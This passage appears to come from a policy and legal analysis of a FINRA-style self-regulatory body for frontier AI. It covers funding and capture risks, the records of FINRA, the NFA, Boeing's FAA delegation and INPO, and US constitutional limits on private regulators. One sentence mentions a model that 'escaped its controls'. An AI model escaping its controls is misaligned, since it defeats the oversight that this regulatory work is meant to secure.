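Thomas suggests a temporary alternative that needs no new statute. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which grants powers over industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust liability. The developers could then write testing guidelines together and submit them to CAISI for approval, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed them. A developer that did not want government contracts could still refuse to take part.

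### Who pays

At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each, 200 specialists would cost $200 million a year. That exceeds NERC's entire 2025 budget of $123 million, as reported in RTO Insider's *FERC Approves NERC, RE Budgets for 2025*. But Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026. The specialists would cost less than 0.03 percent of that, and the total would stay below 0.1 percent even if computers and other staff tripled it.

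The industry can therefore easily afford a competent regulator. It matters more whether companies can use their fees as leverage over it. If Northgate supplied 40 percent of a $200 million budget, its fees would pay for 80 of the 200 specialists. If it could also withhold those fees after failing a test, the staff would know that some of them might lose their jobs over a harsh report. Doubling the budget would not help, because Northgate's fees would double too.

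The Council on Foreign Relations article compares evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate with credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers pay for ratings. That system damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits auditors that developers choose themselves, as under the FRONTIER Act, better than it fits a body like FINRA, because a bond issuer can switch to another agency but a member of a compulsory AI body could not switch to another body.

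Members could still use the budget to weaken a compulsory body. If the industry's governors persuaded the board to cut spending by a third, the rules would stay the same but fewer people would enforce them. Thomas would have the supervising agency approve the budget. He would also have the statute set a minimum levy on computing power, to prevent the industry or the agency from underfunding the body, and a maximum, to prevent its managers from expanding it without limit.

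NERC already has some of these protections. Its statute spreads the cost among the final users of electricity, so no single power company provides much of the money. NERC asked for public comment and consulted its members before its board approved the 2026 budget, according to the American Public Power Association. FERC accepted that budget and those of six regional bodies on October 30, 2025, according to WECC, the regional body for the western grid.

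Fines could also fund a self-regulatory body, but keeping them would give it a reason to punish companies when it was short of cash. NERC has rules on how it can use the penalties it collects, and RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver* reported that NERC needed FERC's permission for an exception.

A government agency can also get its funding from industry. In its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), FERC requests $520 million and expects to recover all of it from the companies it regulates. The companies cannot reduce their bills by complaining to FERC's examiners, because Congress decides how much the agency can spend, but they can lobby Congress. An agency that depends on yearly appropriations may also find it hard to promise an engineer five years' salary.

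The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, while only neutral funders pay for deciding what "safe" means. This would protect the most important decision from the companies it affects. Writing the standards would also be one of the cheaper parts to fund separately. If 20 of the 200 specialists did this work, their salaries would total $20 million a year, which Congress could provide without paying for the rest of the body.

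## How well delegated regulators have performed

A well-funded self-regulatory body with an independent board can still fail to prevent misconduct. FINRA's record is the easiest to study, because its BrokerCheck database shows the career and disciplinary histories of more than a million people. Evidence about other delegated regulators comes mostly from investigations after something went wrong.

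### Repeat offenders among financial advisers

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used BrokerCheck to follow everyone registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. FINRA sorts the entries on advisers' records into 23 categories, some of which, such as personal bankruptcy, need not involve wrongdoing. The paper counts only six as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final regulatory penalties and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award.

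By this measure, 7.28 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. In a typical year, 0.6 percent had new misconduct recorded. The median settlement with a customer was $40,000.

Repeat entries were more common than chance could explain. Of the currently registered advisers with a record, 27 percent had at least two entries. (The paper's abstract and the version that Egan and colleagues published in 2019 both give roughly one-third.) The data covered an average of 3.6 years after an adviser's first entry. If these advisers had faced only the ordinary risk of 0.6 percent a year, the share with a second entry would have been 1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6, or about 2 percent. In fact, 11 percent had another entry a year after the first, and the annual risk was still 1.5 percent in the ninth year.

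Some firms may put more pressure on their staff, so the economists also compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year. Those with a prior record were still 2.4 percentage points more likely to commit new misconduct, making them about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. A single scandal can produce entries in more than one year, which might inflate the early figures, but it is a poor explanation for a higher risk nine years later.

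Employers did punish misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed it lost their jobs within a year, compared with a normal turnover of 19 percent. But 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. They tended to join firms that paid less, employed more past offenders and were less likely to fire people for new misconduct. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

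These findings support checking fitness after entry, because past misconduct predicts further misconduct for years afterward. They also support judging a firm by its control persons, because advisers were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if their firm's executives and officers had misconduct records.

Checking records would still miss most misconduct. Among 100,000 advisers, about 7,280 would have a record and 600 would acquire a new entry in a given year. If advisers with a record are five times as likely as the average adviser to acquire a new entry, they account for about 220 of the 600. Expelling everyone with a record would prevent little more than a third of that year's misconduct and remove about 7,000 people who would not have offended that year.

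The study can't show how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because no comparable group of brokers operates without a self-regulatory body. It also counts only misconduct that someone detected and recorded, so a stricter regulator could have more misconduct on record. And the executives may not have caused their employees' misconduct, since a business that sells risky products to inexperienced customers might attract dishonest people at every level.

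Later research found problems with the records. Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase a customer's complaint from BrokerCheck. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had complaints erased were about 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023.

Employers also punish women more harshly than men for misconduct. *When Harry Fired Sally* (2022), by the same three economists as the original study, reported that women were 20 percent more likely than men to lose their jobs after misconduct and 30 percent less likely to find new ones. A regulator that treated a dismissal as proof of unfitness would repeat this bias.

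### Government audits of the SEC's oversight

The SEC is supposed to notice if FINRA is too lenient. Since 2010, the law has required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years.

InvestmentNews' *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight* quoted an early GAO report as finding "limited or no oversight" by the SEC of FINRA's governance and executive pay. SEC officials said they had put their limited resources into FINRA's regulatory departments, which they thought mattered most to investors. The SEC later widened its inspections, and by 2018 they had covered all ten subjects that Congress told the GAO to examine, according to Mondaq's *GAO reviews SEC oversight of FINRA*.

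A government agency can inspect a delegated regulator often without improving it. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2021) counted 69 SEC reviews of FINRA in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, 45 of which each rechecked FINRA's examination of one brokerage. The SEC office that carried out the reviews judged itself by ten measures, such as whether it had held its meetings with FINRA and processed the tips it received. It could have met all ten without changing anything at FINRA. It also lacked written procedures for tracking whether FINRA fixed the problems it found.

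SEC officials told the GAO that FINRA generally did not have to make those fixes. Federal law contains few specific rules about how FINRA must oversee brokerages, so most findings concerned poor practice rather than violations. The SEC had last taken enforcement action against FINRA in 2011. The SEC's power to punish FINRA therefore plays little part in routine oversight, though it may make FINRA more willing to cooperate.

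In response, the SEC graded its findings by seriousness and set new goals. According to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024), the SEC met its target for findings that FINRA agreed to correct. It could not assess its goal for how quickly FINRA made the corrections, because no finding in fiscal year 2023 was serious enough for that goal to apply. This could mean either that FINRA was doing well or that the inspectors were missing its worst problems.

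The public can't tell which, because the SEC withheld the findings as sensitive. Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again* called the GAO's reviews possibly the only regular, independent look at this part of Wall Street regulation.

Appeals are another check, but *Double Deference in Administrative Law* argues that they are a weaker one than they seem. Supervising agencies defer to self-regulatory bodies, and courts then defer to the agencies. A broker can appeal to the agency and then to a court without either reviewing the case afresh.

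### Peregrine's post office box

Peregrine Financial Group, a futures firm, collapsed in July 2012 after its founder, Russell Wasendorf Sr., attempted suicide and left a signed confession. The firm had claimed to hold more than $220 million of customers' money at U.S. Bank, but according to the CFTC's complaint, the account contained about $5 million. Wasendorf wrote that he had been forging bank statements for nearly 20 years. A judge later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

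The NFA, the self-regulatory body for futures firms, audited Peregrine throughout its final years. Its auditors checked a firm's bank balance by mailing a form to the bank, but Wasendorf had put the address of his own post office box on the forged statements, so the forms went to him. He filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed the form back. He also had the genuine statements delivered to him unopened, so his employees never saw the real balance.

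The NFA had at least one chance to catch Wasendorf. According to later press accounts, the bank itself reported a balance of less than $10 million during a 2011 audit. Wasendorf soon supplied a forged correction showing more than $200 million, and the NFA accepted it.

The fraud ended in 2012, when the NFA began requiring firms to let it confirm balances electronically through a service that contacted the bank directly. Wasendorf could not intercept that request, and he attempted suicide shortly after authorizing it. The NFA and the exchange operator CME Group then set up a system in which banks report customers' balances every day and software compares them with each firm's own figures.

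Berkeley Research Group, which investigated for the NFA's public directors, concluded that the auditors had carried out the required procedures competently. So the main failure was in the design of the check, and a government examiner who mailed the same form would also have received a forged reply.

An AI body that relied on developers' test results would have a similar weakness. Its own engineers would need to run at least some of the tests and confirm that the model they tested was the one customers would use.

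### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA authorizes some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of their own company's designs on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work while the company was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 40 people oversaw them. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the airplane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

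Two MAX airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing had changed MCAS during development so that it could act at lower speeds and move the airplane's tail surface farther. Boeing did not give the FAA any certification documents that explained the change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need did not.

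In its 2020 final report on the MAX, the House transportation committee cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

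Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it and assign advisers to these employees. Managers who interfere with them can face penalties, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. Before delegating approval of a critical feature, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency had also taken over certifying each newly built MAX in 2019, and it only began to share that work with Boeing again in September 2025.

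Boeing's arrangement was not an SRO. An engineer who withheld approval could delay her employer's airplane and annoy the managers who decided her pay, whereas a FINRA examiner works for a separate organization that does not profit when a brokerage sells a new fund. FINRA also writes rules and punishes firms, which Boeing's employees could not do.

The MAX is therefore better evidence about proposals that rely on a developer's own staff, such as Google's attestations and Thomas's in-house safety officers, than about SROs. But an agency that delegates to an SRO could repeat the FAA's mistake. Once it has delegated most of the work, it may no longer know enough to recognize which changes matter.

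### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The usual success story is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the subject of Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. US nuclear companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they feared that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry.

About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant. The team watches operators at work, interviews them and compares what it finds with the best practice elsewhere. An engineer who runs a similar reactor can spot a bad habit that breaks no rule. INPO then grades the plant.

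INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires its members to belong to INPO and can charge them higher premiums if their grades are poor. The other companies have a direct reason to support this, because they share the insurer's losses.

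INPO cannot close a plant, but the government's regulator, the NRC, can. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987, after inspectors learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a harsh letter to the owner's board. The letter achieved much more than INPO's earlier criticism, and the company's leadership changed within months.

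US reactors have become far more reliable since INPO began. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. However, every US operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

The NRC also rewrote its rules after Three Mile Island. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few specialized companies bought up reactors. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) links this competition and consolidation to a 10 percent increase in operating performance.

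Peer review can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressurized water. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage.

### The argument over capture

At a 2023 hearing, Representative Ann Wagner criticized FINRA for being both too powerful and too timid, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023). Some critics of an AI version expect it to be too weak, while others expect it to have too much power.

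Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. INPO fits this view well because it does one job alongside a regulator that writes binding rules and can close nuclear plants. The GAO's audits show that a supervisor can be formally in place and still learn little about how well its delegate performs.

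Most supporters of a self-regulatory body for AI also want a government agency to supervise it. Steele's objection is therefore strongest against voluntary plans and plans that would start before the supervising agency had enough staff.

Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, objects to who would be in charge, noting that AI companies are warning about their own technology while asking for more freedom to regulate themselves. She wants workers and civil society to have a say. FINRA, the NFA and INPO offer little evidence of how well that would work. FINRA's public governors can be independent of the industry without representing the people it affects.

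The most direct complaints about leniency concern FINRA's penalties. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, considered the fines too low. Bennett said some larger brokerages found it cheaper to pay a few million dollars from time to time than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have carried FINRA's "restricted" label in the first year, when none did. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so some of its clients benefit from criticism of brokerages.

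The rehiring that Egan and colleagues found is consistent with a lenient regulator but does not prove capture. Congress wrote the list of events that disqualify a broker, and many customer settlements are not on it. FINRA may have let some of these advisers stay because the law gave it no clear reason to remove them.

The Cato Institute (2026) expects government supervision of any AI body that writes standards, investigates companies and punishes them to tighten over time, as it did for stock exchanges. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the exchanges to govern themselves while the government kept a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door." That approach left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. Cato argues that an AI body with these powers would need such close supervision that it would lose the speed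 that justified creating it.

The SEC has extensive control over FINRA's rules and appeals, but according to the GAO, it has had far less influence over FINRA's daily work, where many of the SEC's findings are only recommendations.

Cato would split the job among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. One might test models for cyber risks under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, while another might test for biological risks under the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would set a minimum standard for all of them. A federal agency would either make any decision to block a model or review it before it took effect.

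Cato acknowledges that companies might seek out the most lenient body. The adviser data suggest this risk is real, since advisers with misconduct records tended to move to firms that tolerated misconduct. Giving each body a different type of risk to oversee would limit companies' choice, but a general-purpose model can help with both hacking and biology. Northgate, the invented chatbot company, might then need to satisfy several bodies, or might persuade one that another should take the lead.

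The Washington Examiner has published arguments on both sides. In *The fifth branch of government needs to go*, David Burton of the Heritage Foundation denies that the industry controls FINRA. He describes a board that chooses its own successors, meets in secret and is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. He would return FINRA's powers to the SEC, or at least require FINRA to be much more open.

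Burton overstates the board's independence, because member firms elect some of the governors. But the GAO's censored reports support his description of the SEC's oversight as "private".

In the Washington Examiner article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a lobbying firm's chief AI officer, supports a self-regulatory body for AI, though he considers regulatory capture a serious danger. Like Thomas, he would not let the body's members decide which companies the rules cover, and he wants a federal agency to have the power to rewrite the rules and to review serious penalties before they take effect. Under his proposal, any compulsory system would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

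Thomas answers the objection that AI companies would capture the body by arguing that they would want it to be strict with their competitors. Each rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one member should always benefit when the body enforces it. He would also give the body a legal duty to enforce its rules and let the supervising agency act against companies directly.

Rivalry among brokerages didn't solve the problem. Firms with clean records competed for years with firms that hired offenders, and the clean firms would presumably have gained from tougher enforcement. Peregrine's competitors might also have wanted to expose it, but they couldn't see its bank account. Thomas's other safeguards, especially the agency's power to act on its own, therefore matter more than rivalry.

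In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) cites international accounting standards as evidence that a private body can become more independent. The committee that wrote them began in 1973 as what he calls a "club" of the profession. After the SEC refused to recognize its rules, the founders replaced it in 2001 with a board whose members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a separate foundation. In 2009, regulators gained a veto over who could join.

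This is a good precedent for writing AI safety standards, but the accounting board does not inspect companies or punish them. The reform also depended on a government agency that could withhold something companies needed. AI companies would have less reason to accept a similar reform if they could sell their models without anyone's approval.

### From thousands of members to a handful

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, as Hoefer points out, while an AI body might begin with only a few. With thousands of firms, a regulator can use statistics to find the worst ones, as FINRA does under Rule 4111. Six AI developers would be too few to compare this way, and their products might differ too much.

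It would also be hard to tell whether the body was working. Suppose each of six developers has a 10 percent chance of a serious violation each year, and a good regulator would halve that chance. Over five years, the developers would average three violations under a useless regulator and 1.5 under a good one. But the chance of no more than one violation under the useless regulator is about 18 percent, and the chance of three or more under the good one is about 19 percent. If Congress relied on these counts when Hoefer's five-year limit expired, it could easily close an effective body or renew a useless one. It would need other evidence, such as how often inspectors found problems before anyone was hurt.

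Expulsion is a less credible threat in a small industry. If FINRA expels a brokerage with 40 brokers, the customers can move their accounts. If an AI body expelled Northgate, it could disrupt millions of users and lose a large share of its members' expertise. The body would need penalties it was willing to use, such as delaying one model or restricting one feature.

A small membership also weakens one of the main reasons for delegating. The SEC would struggle to inspect thousands of brokerages by itself, but an agency could station officials at six AI companies, much as the NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The main argument for a private body would then be that it could hire better engineers and update its tests faster than the agency could.

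Peer pressure works best in a small group. The chief executives of the companies in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) all know one another, and a bad grade stands out among so few members. But when INPO began, most of its members sold electricity in separate territories, so a company could share a safety lesson without losing customers to the others. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a description of how one model escaped its controls might also reveal how its developer trained it.

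AI companies have some reason to worry about one another's accidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced after the break-in at Hugging Face, would apply to OpenAI's competitors as well. But an accident at one developer could also send its customers to a rival, whereas households served by the only electric company in town could rarely switch.

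## Constitutional limits on delegation in the United States

A self-regulatory body for AI could lose a constitutional challenge even if it did its job well. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president, and neither to private organizations. Courts have therefore developed the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may exercise government power only if a government agency keeps authority over it. The central question in recent lawsuits over stockbroking and horse racing was how much authority the agency must keep when the private body punishes someone.

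### Two coal laws

In 1935, Congress let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half of its miners agree on maximum working hours that would bind every other coal company. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), partly because the companies setting the hours might have interests opposed to those of the other companies that had to follow them.

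Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which set the prices.

Judges still use the test from *Adkins*. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) wrote that a private body using government power must remain subordinate to an agency, and that the agency must have "authority and surveillance" over what the body does. He was writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

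The Supreme Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund for affordable communications services, and the company's forecasts help determine how much telecom companies must pay into it. According to Duncan, the Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget, gave it directions and could review its work from scratch. The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic".

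An AI body that tested models and sent the results to an agency would be in a similar position, as long as the agency decided how to respond. But judging whether a model is safe requires much more discretion than arithmetic. If the body's judgments bound companies directly, *Consumers' Research* would offer it much less protection.

### Expelling Alpine Securities

Alpine Securities, a brokerage accused of breaking FINRA's rules, sued to stop FINRA's expedited proceeding to expel it. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* describes Alpine's alternative arguments that FINRA was either a private body with too much government power or a government body whose officers were not properly appointed.

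In a November 2024 ruling, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, objected that a brokerage's expulsion from FINRA could take effect before the SEC had heard the brokerage's appeal. Most brokerages cannot lawfully trade without belonging to FINRA, so a private organization could put Alpine out of business before any government official had considered the case. If the SEC reversed the expulsion a year later, Alpine might have no customers left.

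National Law Review reported that the court found Alpine would probably win its private nondelegation claim to the extent that FINRA could expel it "without governmental superintendence or control". The resulting narrow injunction, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or the time for requesting a review had run out.

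According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the three judges agreed about expulsion but split 2–1 over FINRA's broader authority, and the majority did not decide whether the government must appoint FINRA's officers. The decision also left open whether FINRA counts as part of the government for constitutional purposes, a question basic to nearly all of Alpine's claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues*. Because the injunction was preliminary, the court decided only that Alpine was likely to succeed on the expulsion claim.

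Alpine asked the Supreme Court for further relief, but the Court declined to hear the case on June 2, 2025, which does not mean it endorsed the lower court's decision. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) noted that the denial left FINRA's structure intact while allowing future challenges.

The case then returned to a trial court. On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell ruled that Alpine and another brokerage, Scottsdale Capital Advisors, had not adequately pleaded most of their constitutional claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). She held that their remaining claim, for a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court.

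### Who writes the rules of horse racing

The horse-racing cases challenge a private body's power to investigate and fine, as well as the power to exclude that was at issue in Alpine's case. In 2020, Congress authorized a nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, oversees it.

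At first, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, for example, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views. In 2022, the Fifth Circuit held that this limit on the FTC's review made the private body superior to the agency.

Congress responded by letting the FTC repeal, add to or modify the Authority's rules, using language from the law that governs the SEC and FINRA. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have accepted this arrangement for rulemaking. The Authority can still draft the rules because the FTC makes the final policy decisions.

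Thomas's plan for AI could be unconstitutional because it would let the supervising agency edit the body's rules only on listed subjects. That limit might be constitutional if the agency could also reject any rule for policy reasons. If the agency had to approve every rule that fit the statute, the plan would have the same flaw as the original horse racing scheme.

### Who punishes the horse owners

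The circuits disagree about enforcement. The Authority, largely through another private organization, decides whom to investigate, demands records, conducts searches, brings charges and imposes fines. An administrative law judge and then the FTC can review a sanction, but it takes effect in the meantime unless one of them stays it.

Duncan gives the example of a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer and found the buckets, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the punishment, and the FTC declined to review it. The FTC's commissioners therefore never decided whether to search the trailer, charge the veterinarian or bar him.

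The Fifth Circuit concluded that review after the punishment came too late. There may be no review at all if someone settles to avoid the cost of a fight. The Authority can also ask a federal court for an injunction without involving the FTC before or afterwards. The court compared this arrangement to a city that let private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, subject to later review by the police and the mayor. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

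The Sixth Circuit, whose territory includes Kentucky and Ohio, put more weight on what the FTC could do if it chose. It reasoned that the FTC could, for example, use its rulemaking power to forbid overbroad demands for records or to give suspects a full hearing and a free lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton as calling the Authority "subordinate to" the FTC.

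The Fifth Circuit replied that Congress had assigned investigation and enforcement to the private bodies, so the FTC could not take those jobs away by rule. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to read one statute. A legislature designing an AI regulator could avoid that disagreement by writing the agency's control over enforcement into the law.

The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In June 2025, it set aside all three circuits' decisions and told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again that December, and the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions again on June 11, 2026. In July, FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reported that the Eighth Circuit, which had sided with the Sixth in 2024, had not yet issued its new decision. The Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, so the law remained in force in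 most of its territory.

Both sides have reason to want a final ruling. Oklahoma and its fellow challengers asked the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority responded on August 28, according to its *Certificate of Compliance* (2026). FBT Gibbons reported that the Authority also planned to ask the Court to review its loss in the Fifth Circuit.

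### How far the FINRA comparison helps

Supporters of the horse-racing law cited FINRA because courts have repeatedly upheld its relationship with the SEC. The Fifth Circuit answered that the SEC has powers the FTC lacks. The SEC can investigate brokerages itself, enforce FINRA's rules, take away FINRA's power to enforce them and remove FINRA's directors. Unlike the SEC, FINRA cannot sue violators in federal court to enforce securities law.

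This helps proposals that closely copy FINRA but doesn't guarantee that courts would uphold them. Duncan expressly took no position on whether FINRA's own arrangement is constitutional. He also observed that several of the older decisions in FINRA's favor had considered its role in writing rules, not a challenge to its executive power.

Thomas would let the supervising agency act against AI companies directly, which should count in his plan's favor. But only the board could remove its directors. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority has a similar rule, and the Fifth Circuit cited it as a sign that the FTC had too little control. A provision meant to protect the board from political pressure could therefore make the self-regulatory body easier to challenge.

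Challengers could also raise the concern in *Carter Coal* about companies governing their rivals. The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that the Authority's directors had a financial interest in regulating their competitors, because the challengers had not shown one. An AI company might find this easier to show. If Northgate's vice president sat on the board and voted to refuse a license to Pelican, a startup whose model competed with Northgate's, Pelican could cite Northgate's sales figures as evidence of a financial interest. A rule keeping industry governors out of individual license decisions would remove much of the problem.

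### Whether board members need government appointments

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint the government's principal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers. FINRA's governors are not appointed in any of these ways.

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that a copy of FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional. He reasons that people who examine firms, enforce federal law and write regulations exercise executive power, so they must hold office under the Appointments Clause. FINRA's staff and governors do not. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

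The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim about horse racing. It applied the Supreme Court's decision in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) and concluded that the Authority was not a government entity, so the Appointments Clause did not apply to its directors. Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the court should have asked how much federal power the directors held, because otherwise Congress could avoid constitutional limits by giving government powers to a private corporation.

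Cato's point is serious, and the Supreme Court could adopt it. The best reply to Morgan is therefore to change how an AI body chooses its board, instead of relying on the courts to keep treating such bodies as private. Congress has done this before with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors and whose members the SEC appoints. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted those appointments, although it struck down a rule that made the members too hard to remove.

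If the Commerce Department supervised an AI body, Congress could let the secretary of commerce appoint the board. That would help answer both of Alpine's arguments, since the body's leaders would be properly appointed and the department would control it. But AI companies would lose the power to elect governors or veto independent candidates, which Thomas wanted them to have. The body might also have to give companies the same constitutional protections that a government agency must. Morgan also objects to the role of FINRA's examiners, so Congress would need to reserve the most important enforcement decisions for appointed officers.

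### Juries

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties. The SEC therefore cannot impose such a penalty through its own administrative judges if the defendant wants a jury. The decision did not settle whether a private regulator's fines also require one.

Alpine and Scottsdale raised that question, and Judge Howell sent them to the appeals court. In October 2026, a Florida racehorse trainer asked a federal court to throw out doping sanctions, partly because he had not had a jury (Minsky, 2026, *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions*). People who take part in covered races agree to the Authority's procedures, but courts have not decided whether that agreement is a knowing and voluntary waiver of the right to a jury, according to FBT Gibbons. An AI developer that had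 to join a self-regulatory body to stay in business could also dispute whether it had voluntarily waived that right.

Thomas would have the supervising agency impose substantial fines. This may not solve the problem, because *Jarkesy* also involved fines imposed by an agency. A safer law would require the government to seek large fines in federal court. Licensing decisions are probably less open to this challenge, since *Jarkesy* dealt with money penalties.

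### Supervisors the president can dismiss

The president used to be able to dismiss the leaders of many US agencies only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for FTC commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had allowed the protection.

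Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the reasoning extends to the heads of other agencies that exercise executive power. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts treated the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as different. An agency that licensed AI developers would be hard to fit into either exception.

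If an AI agency suspended Northgate's license and Northgate's chief executive complained to the president, the president could dismiss the agency's head and choose a replacement who would lift the suspension. The president could also use this power to punish Northgate for something unrelated to safety.

Giving the private body more independence from the agency would weaken the argument that it is subordinate, so Congress would have to rely on other restraints. It could list the grounds for each decision, require written reasons and let a company, or the private body itself, challenge a decision in court. These restraints wouldn't stop a president from replacing the agency's head, but the new head would have to explain why a model that had failed a safety test days earlier now deserved a license.

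### Frazier's warning

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas considers the case for delegation in *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, a paper featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He accepts that the government knows less about AI than developers do, and that its rules come too slowly or apply arbitrarily. The science of testing models also needs investment and a research community, which current government institutions are poorly suited to provide. Other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run solely by the US government.

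Frazier considers this a serious but incomplete argument for giving private experts substantial authority. He warns that audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and that its supporters may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers.

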